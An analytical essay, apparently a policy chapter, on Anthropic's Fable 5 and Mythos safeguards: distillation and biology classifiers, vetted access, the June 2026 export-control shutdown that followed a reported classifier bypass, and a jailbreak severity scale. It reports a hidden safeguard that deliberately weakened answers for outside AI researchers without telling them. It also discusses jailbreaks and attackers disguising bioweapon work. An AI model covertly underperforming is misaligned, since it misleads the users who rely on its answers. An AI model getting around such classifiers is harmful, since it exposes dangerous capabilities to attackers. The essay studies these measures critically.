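In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts $x_i$ and collects its answers $y_i$. It then adjusts its own model's parameters $\theta$ to make those answers as probable as possible, typically by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The second model learns to imitate the first, so its developer doesn't have to work out how to produce such good answers. Lambert thinks reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, are especially useful for this. He hypothesizes that a company could stop people from extracting them only by making its model much less intelligent.

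Anthropic announced the distillation classifier in its launch post, alongside the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Like them, it has a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Someone trying to copy the model can still collect Opus 4.8's answers, so the fallback limits the quality of the copy but doesn't prevent copying.

Distillation is also hard to recognise from a single request. A student and a rival developer may want the same maths problem solved, and the rival's request is distillation only if the answer is used to train another model. A request for the model's hidden reasoning is more suspicious, as is an account that sends thousands of systematically varied problems.

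The security argument for the classifier is that a copy may gain some of Fable 5's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own service, so they can't stop anyone from using another company's model to attack a hospital. If that company published its model's parameters, nobody could withdraw them. Blocking distillation could therefore protect people who have never used Claude.

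Preventing copying also protects Anthropic's income. A competitor that can imitate Fable 5 cheaply can undercut its price, and about a week before the launch, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The system card also describes the hidden safeguard on AI research as one of its "competitive use safeguards". That name doesn't prove a commercial motive, and a measure that helps a company's finances can still reduce a real danger. But outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence when a company gives a safety argument for a measure that also protects its sales. Lambert thought that Anthropic disclosed too little in its complaints about distillation by Chinese companies for them to be fully believable.

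Other critics called Anthropic hypocritical. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov observes that the company built its models from the open internet, then treated people who built models from its outputs as thieves. This is a reasonable complaint about who should profit from copied material, but it doesn't answer the security argument, because a copied model could be dangerous regardless of how Anthropic obtained its training data.

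### Restricting countries, owners or topics

After the reversal, Anthropic gave another reason for restricting help with AI development. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept adversaries from using Claude to narrow that lead, for instance by optimising their own chips. The article also reports the company's statement that bans on building competing systems were standard in the industry.

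Anthropic also restricts use by people in certain countries and by companies with owners there. Lambert mentions that Anthropic's terms ban Chinese AI labs. These rules are decisions about who gets access, and they fit the national security reason more closely than a classifier does, because a classifier treats an American university and a Chinese chip company alike.

A banned company can still hide its location or buy access through an intermediary. A classifier then provides a second line of defence, but it also hinders permitted customers with the same interests. A rule based on ownership, by contrast, excludes even a foreign-owned company that wants help with its payroll.

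Anthropic's reasons therefore support restricting different groups. National security gives little reason to hinder an American academic who isn't working for an adversary. Concern about weak safeguards gives no reason to hinder a rival whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's, whatever its nationality. Only the commercial reason covers every competitor, even one whose models were perfectly safe.

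### What visibility left unsettled

Langdon Winner argued that the design of a device can settle a political issue, and the hidden safeguard did so for a day or two. Anthropic's staff could use the underlying model for AI research at full strength, while outside developers got weaker help with some of the same work. No legislature or competition authority had chosen this arrangement.

The safeguard was also harder to contest than Winner's low bridges. A bus driver can see that a bus won't fit under a bridge, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so users wouldn't know there was a decision to appeal. They could object to the policy only because Anthropic had described it in the system card. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, since a company that said nothing might have kept such a safeguard running for years.

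The people affected got the policy changed faster than a legislature would have. Their influence came from publicity, though, so a little-known researcher with the same complaint would probably have achieved less. They also had to object after the launch, since most outside researchers first learned of the policy from the published card. Anthropic had consulted its own models during development, giving them documents about the safeguards and interviewing them for concerns.

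Users can now report a mistaken block or file an appeal. This helps people whose requests the classifier has mislabeled, but not those who are building a competing model and think they should be allowed to.

That disagreement continued after the apology. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build applications that compete with its own. The comparison is a good objection to the commercial reason for the restriction but a weaker one to the safety reason, because a rival word processor doesn't pose the kind of danger that Anthropic attributes to a rival AI system.

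Companies don't normally have to help their competitors, and in June an AI developer could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The restriction matters more the further those alternatives fall behind Fable 5. Anthropic defends the ban by saying that the whole industry has similar terms, but those terms make the ban worse for new competitors, because switching to another leading company would not free them from it.

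If weak safeguards are the main worry, Anthropic could let any developer with safeguards as good as its own use its best model for AI research. Someone other than Anthropic should then compare the safeguards and hear appeals, because otherwise Anthropic would be deciding which of its competitors to help.

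## Biology: the same question from a researcher and from an attacker

A request for ransomware reveals the user's intent, but a request about biology often doesn't, because preventing or treating a disease can involve the same work as causing one. The makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and warns that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

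Anthropic's viral shell test raises the same problem. In the test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell that carries a gene therapy. Someone developing a therapy and someone designing a dangerous virus could ask for this kind of prediction in the same words. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished candidates, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

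### From a narrow block to a wide one, and part of the way back

In 2025 Anthropic's biology classifiers covered only a small set of weapons-related requests. They were meant to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic had already exempted some users after vetting them by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

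By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific tasks, and it worried about well-resourced groups using them for high-risk research. Scientists in a state weapons programme probably don't need help with the basics, but they would ask about research problems, which a narrow classifier lets through.

Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In the meantime, even a question about a blood test could go to the less capable Opus model.

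On 7 August Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could help more with symptoms, test results and school biology, and could give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests that the classifier still blocked went to Opus 5.

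Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so a virologist may have noticed no improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% reduction in blocks more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

The remaining block hinders drug researchers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many medicines. When two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic selected and published this result, so it may overstate the model's ability, but even half that advantage would matter to a small drug company.

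### How many harmful requests get through

In its August announcement, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how many harmful requests get past the classifier. The announcement also omits the text of the new rules and the names of the experts who commented on them.

Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened safety. A developer can reduce false positives without weakening safety by making the classifier better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones. It can also reduce them by shrinking the safety margin, which may let through some dangerous requests near the boundary. Anthropic describes doing both.

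Suppose the old classifier blocked 100,000 harmless biology requests and missed one of 100 malicious ones. The new classifier blocks only 15,000 harmless requests. If it still misses one malicious request, the change is a clear improvement. If it misses three, the change is an improvement only if the benefit of 85,000 additional answers outweighs the harm from answering two more malicious requests. This means the harm $H$ from answering an attacker must be less than 42,500 times the benefit $B$ lost by blocking a legitimate user.

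The August change was probably right, because an explanation of a blood test is of little use to someone making a weapon. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the classifier let through only requests of that kind. A miss rate measured by independent testers would help them judge that claim, and attackers would learn much less from it than from the rules themselves.

Outsiders also have little basis for estimating $H$. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, though it had let third parties review a near-final version for several other risks. The review recommended an independent assessment because Anthropic's own relied largely on subjective evidence.

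### What vetting adds to the calculation

Vetting can supply some of the information that a request lacks. By the rule derived for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, a developer should block a request when the probability of misuse $p$ is greater than $B/(B+H)$. This is the same as blocking when the odds of misuse, $p/(1-p)$, are greater than $B/H$. If everyone sends the same text, $p$ is simply $q$, the share of senders who mean harm. Now suppose that vetting admits a share $a$ of the attackers and a share $g$ of the legitimate users. The developer should block the people it has admitted only if

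$$\frac{a}{g}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{B}{H}.$$

Suppose a million people send the same virology question, and 100 of them are attackers. Suppose also that $H$ is 100,000 times $B$, so the developer should block when $p$ is above about 0.001%, and that half of the legitimate users can pass the vetting.

| Group | Legitimate users | Attackers | Probability of misuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
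| General public | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% | Block |
| Vetted group, if 1% of attackers get in | 499,950 | 1 | 0.0002% | Answer |
| Vetted group, if 10% of attackers get in | 499,950 | 10 | 0.002% | Block |

Blocking the question is right for the public whether vetting is careful or careless. Blocking it for the vetted group is wrong if vetting is careful, but becomes right once about five of the 100 attackers get in, so a developer needs a fairly good idea of how often its vetting fails.

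The example assumes that a vetted attacker can do no more harm than any other. That may be false in biology, since a vetted scientist probably already has a laboratory and the skill to use it. If this made $H$ ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 0.0001%, and the developer should block even the carefully vetted group. But an honest professional may also benefit more from an answer than a member of the public would, which would raise $B$ and favour answering.

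### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Approved scientists get Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. In June the company said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic says life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

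The programme also covers the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On Anthropic's later protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. As ordinary models catch up, developers will have to restrict more of them or accept that the public can use these abilities.

In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a separate model for life scientists, available to approved business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to get it since 11 September. Customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. Dyno Therapeutics took part in OpenAI's testing. In one task, the model had to predict the function of unpublished sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. Its best of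 ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms for using its general models. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the institution to declare that it has background checks where appropriate, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These controls guard against an attacker who has passed vetting better than a one-time ID check does, because they continue after approval. But OpenAI can end access at its "sole discretion" without a refund, so a laboratory could lose the model in the middle of a project.

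In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI argues that advanced AI should give an advantage to institutions that defend against biological threats. This involves deciding who gets access to the technology as well as preventing its misuse.

### Does access control solve the problem?

The idea of vetting users instead of restricting the model predates these programmes. *Structured access* (2022) gives the example of a developer who doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and refuse access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis.

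Wybitul goes further and argues that access controls resolve the dual-use dilemma. His argument is strongest where a developer already refuses to answer questions, as Anthropic does for professional biology under its June block.

Requiring verification for questions that a model already answers burdens legitimate users, but Wybitul thinks the burden would be small even if a developer applied the requirement crudely. He estimates from data on Claude's use that checking every question related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, while Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. The average share of queries affected understates the burden on people who study pathogens, who would need approval for much of their work.

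Access controls still need a classifier to recognise which questions require approval. If an attacker can make a virology question look like basic biology, the system won't require a certificate. Wybitul would make this harder by refusing borderline requests from unapproved users, but those users would then have more harmless requests refused. He also suggests storing a model's virology knowledge in a separate module that works only for authorised users. An attacker who avoided detection by keeping the module from activating would also lose access to that knowledge. This would be a much stronger barrier than a classifier, but Wybitul says it is entirely theoretical.

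His proposal works best when experts can divide a dangerous project into parts and restrict only those that legitimate users seldom need. He acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts essential for harmless work. In that case, separating researchers from attackers depends almost entirely on the certificate. Access controls can therefore make the dilemma much less severe, but they don't fully solve it.

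### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also start from the model's lack of context. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they point out that a phishing email looks like any other email, because the malicious part is the attachment or the page it links to. A model would have to stop writing emails altogether to avoid ever writing a phishing email. They argue that a model that could never assist bioterrorists would also have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic came close to such a blanket refusal two years later and, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, blocked a great many harmless questions.

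Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The equivalent in biology would be controls on materials, equipment and laboratories, since they think the hardest steps for a bioterrorist are physical. They also expect developers to find misuse more easily by reviewing hundreds of requests from an account than by judging each request as it arrives.

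Their point about context still holds, but their estimate of the danger from AI is dated. They wrote that information about creating pathogens was already easy to find online and that AI would help with such work only in the way it helps with most knowledge work. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker help that isn't available anywhere else. This is the company's own assessment, but if it's right, an attacker who is blocked from using the model can't get the same help elsewhere.

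In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow for this when they discuss intimate images. A model can't tell whether the person in an image consented, but they still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images. Like the blocking rule, their reasoning depends on how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

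The potential harm may justify a broad block in biology too. A phishing email that gets past a filter usually does limited damage, but nobody can recall a contagious virus once it is released. This is a reason to have controls at the model, in the laboratory and at the point of access, since any one may fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for defences outside the model supports vetting as well as controls on laboratories.

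### Who vetting leaves out, and who gets past it

Vetting favours large institutions. OpenAI asks applicants for its biology programme to divide sensitive duties among different people and to cover certain costs if someone using their access breaks the terms. A university hospital has administrators and lawyers for this, but a laboratory with three scientists may not. Most organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to request GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription doesn't automatically give them access.

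Both companies also began with US organisations. Researchers elsewhere who have to wait several months can fall behind competitors who already have the model. The delay could also slow work on a local outbreak, a concern also raised in the argument over who should see the bird flu methods. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. The subscriptions make Claude cheaper but don't remove the block on advanced biology.

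Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and manually approve people who can't get the usual certificate. This would help some excluded researchers, but staff would have to judge institutions they don't know, which would make it easier for attackers to deceive them.

Attackers try to hide who they are and what their work is for. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes someone in an unsupported region who reached Claude through US-based infrastructure, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The researchers also disguised the purpose of their work. Single requests could look legitimate, and Anthropic acted on the overall pattern, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case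 for reviewing accounts. The company's findings met some scepticism, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*.

These users got around limits on location and ordinary accounts, so the case doesn't show how often a full review of an institution would fail. A vetted programme could have the same problem, however, if the developer approves a shared platform but knows little about the people using it.

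Stricter vetting doesn't always make the admitted group safer, because the inequality above depends on the ratio $a/g$. If a new requirement keeps out half of the remaining attackers and half of the remaining legitimate users, the probability of misuse within the group stays the same and only half as many researchers benefit. A certificate is useful if it is harder for attackers to get than for honest scientists. A requirement that mainly tests whether an institution is rich or American may not meet that standard.

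### Who writes the classifier's rules

Anthropic wrote the biology classifier's rules and chose the experts who commented on them. It also has interests in biology. NDTV reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. There is no evidence that these interests affected the rules or anyone's application, but Anthropic could end up competing with some of the scientists it vets.

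Anthropic calls the biology classifier's rules a constitution, the same word it uses for the document that describes how Claude should behave. It published that document in full as *Claude's constitution*. For the classifier, the August announcement gives only a diagram and examples. A complete list of blocked topics might help an attacker, but Anthropic has published broad categories for cybersecurity and could do the same for biology.

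In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI for its Public Record, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The results give a reason to involve people outside the company, but the survey covered general hopes, fears and attitudes to regulation, not which biology questions a model should answer or who should qualify for access.

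In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The organisers condensed the results into 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with 58 of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Anthropic reported that the values in the two sets overlapped by about half. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's, and compared the two models.

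A similar process could work for the biology classifier, because Anthropic also trains it from written rules. Experts would still have to decide which virology questions are dangerous, since most people couldn't tell. But the public could help decide how much medical research to give up for a given reduction in risk, what should count as a legitimate research institution, and who should hear appeals. The 2023 experiment left Anthropic free to ignore the public's rules. A new one would produce a collective decision only if a law required all developers to follow the result and gave the people affected a way to contest it.

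## The US export control order of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It issued the order in a private letter to Anthropic after Amazon reported a bypass. The government lifted the ban once Anthropic had trained a better classifier.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, after telling the government several times that it planned to. Officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used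 Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon's chief executive met White House officials and President Trump approved the restriction soon afterwards.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).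 By about 10 p.m. every customer had lost access.

The order did not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The identity checks it already ran on some accounts would not have been enough, since an American driving licence doesn't normally show the holder's nationality. Business accounts were even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers may have built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which could let foreign employees use them indirectly. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

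Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), they included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

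| Period | Who needed a licence | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Nobody | The public | Approved partners |
| 12–26 June | All foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Foreign nationals, except for Mythos 5 at listed partners and for Anthropic's own staff | No customers | Listed US companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | Nobody | The public, with a new classifier | Approved US organisations, with more partners to follow |

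### How export law reached a hosted model

American export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The law also treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the same office, that is a "deemed export" to India. The Dutch government had used a similarly broad definition of an export when it required a licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper.

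The Commerce Department normally controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter was the first to place export controls on access to an AI model.

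He gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

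Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Fable 5's users receive answers but not the model itself, much as with other online software. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to such software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

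Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument the department might make in reply, that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because a foreign developer can copy much of the model through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with a model a deemed export.

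Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case if it targeted the model's answers. An answer that helps someone build or use equipment for cyberattacks might count as controlled technology. This could justify stopping foreigners from getting such answers, but not from getting harmless ones, such as help with payroll. To bar all foreign use on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers couldn't block the dangerous answers. The legality of the access rule would then depend partly on how well the classifiers worked.

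The ban was also much broader than the danger addressed by the military-intelligence regulation, which names particular countries. The order covered Canadians and Germans too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for the kind of letter the department had sent (S&P Global, 2026).

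Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so Legion no longer needed a quick ruling to regain access to the model.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could find the same flaws. The models it tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, a foreign intelligence service could have got the same help from a model that Lutnick's order didn't cover.

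Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and agreed. She called the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work and thought the government's response was "way out of line". She was not wholly independent, because Anthropic had asked her to review the report, but she had relevant experience. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that she had advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which may help explain why officials distrusted her review but is not evidence that she was wrong.

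Other experts, who had not been hired to investigate, took the same side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. Their claim that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers did restrict access to dangerous capabilities, but nobody has published evidence that Amazon's researchers reached those capabilities.

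The government's side is much less well documented. The government did not publish the order, and reporters who obtained copies found that it referred to military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries but did not give the underlying facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and denied that it was based on a phone call. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that assesses models. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

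Officials may have had classified evidence, and the other companies that called may have told them something worse. A better argument for the government than the one Sacks gave is that a minor bypass found within two days could be a sign that a serious one was close, especially since the UK AI Security Institute had already made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak. On this view, the government was right to stop the model without waiting to find out.

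The government's treatment of other models makes that argument harder to accept as it stands. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, mentions that in April the same British institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. So the government apparently tolerated a badly broken safeguard on a weaker model but not a slightly broken one on a stronger model. This can be a sensible policy, since the expected harm depends on both how likely a safeguard is to fail and what capabilities its failure exposes, but the government published no estimate of either.

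On the available evidence, Anthropic was right about what the researchers had obtained. But calling the bypass minor doesn't settle whether a company should keep selling such a capable model when its safeguards might fail more seriously.

### A rule about people for a fault in a classifier

The reported bypass worked regardless of the user's nationality. An American ransomware gang could have used it as easily as a Russian one, but the order legally barred only the Russian gang. The order also covered Mythos 5, which approved partners had used with fewer safeguards from the start, even though a weakness in Fable 5's classifiers gave no reason to distrust those partners.

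Lutnick discussed safeguards again in his later letters. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, after Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the promises Anthropic had made in return, none of which concerned foreign users: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

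The settlement led to more false positives for users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks. Moussouris had written that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's test results are evidence against her first claim, at least for the technique in the report, but the extra false positives support her second. Although the ban had been on foreigners, the new blocks applied to everyone and made the product slightly less useful for Americans too.

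Neither the government nor Anthropic argued publicly about whether foreign nationals should have such a capability. A case for restricting them would begin with the military-intelligence services the order mentioned. Anthropic already tried to keep its models from users in adversary countries, so the government would also have had to explain what it gained by barring people in allied ones. A case against restricting them would be that a Canadian hospital needs to find flaws in its software as much as an American one does, and that an attacker who breaks into a foreign supplier may reach its American customers. Intermediate options included exempting allied countries or licensing foreign organisations one at a time.

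Anthropic disputed the severity of the bypass and the fairness of the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. The four House members asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, but not whether a worldwide ban on foreigners was a good idea. Nobody involved had a pressing reason to consider that question once the classifier had settled the immediate dispute.

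The letters set the terms of foreign access without giving reasons. Under the arrangement of 26 June, a Canadian employed by a listed American power company could use Mythos 5, but a Canadian power company could not. Since 1 July, foreign nationals have been able to use Fable 5 on the same terms as Americans because the government no longer objects, although no one decided that they should have equal access.

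### Was it only an emergency stop?

The order may have had little to do with nationality. Officials first asked Anthropic to take both models down for everyone, and turned to export law only when the company refused. An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately but can restrict only exports, so the order had to be directed at foreigners' access. Officials may well have expected Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone, though the order didn't require this. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes this approach as "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later".

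This is a fair reading of 12 June, and an emergency stop can be justified even if the alarm turns out to be false. Let $s$ be the probability that the safeguards have a serious flaw, $R$ the harm that such a flaw would allow in one day, and $L$ the loss from a day without the models, including delayed repairs to software. Keeping the models off for another day is worthwhile while

$$sR > L.$$

Officials had seen a new and alarming report that Friday evening, so they might reasonably have thought $s$ was high. Each test that found nothing worse should have lowered their estimate. The stop could therefore have been justified at first but not by the second week.

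But the emergency doesn't account for everything officials said and did. On the first day, one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That is a reason to delay the capability itself, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not address it. Another official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July Kessler reminded companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary review that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls, so what may have begun as an emergency measure remained a threat.

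The government also went beyond a simple stop when it restored access to Mythos 5, because it chose which organisations would get the model back. When a regulator lifts an emergency ban on a medicine, everyone who was taking it can normally get it again.

Anthropic and the government used the time the shutdown gave them to improve the classifier. As far as is publicly known, they did not use it to decide who abroad should have these models. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If it can identify foreign users, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. That would spare many people a needless loss of access, but it would also remove much of the domestic pressure that helped keep the June order short.

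### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no shared way to rate the bypass's severity. Anthropic proposed one when Fable 5 returned, and by 3 July it had published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, which the software industry has used for about two decades to rate ordinary security flaws.

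The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores on four criteria: capability gain over an attacker's existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Capability gain gets the top score for expert-level output or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted researcher keeps secret may get zero.

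A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic allows assessors to raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but not to lower it.

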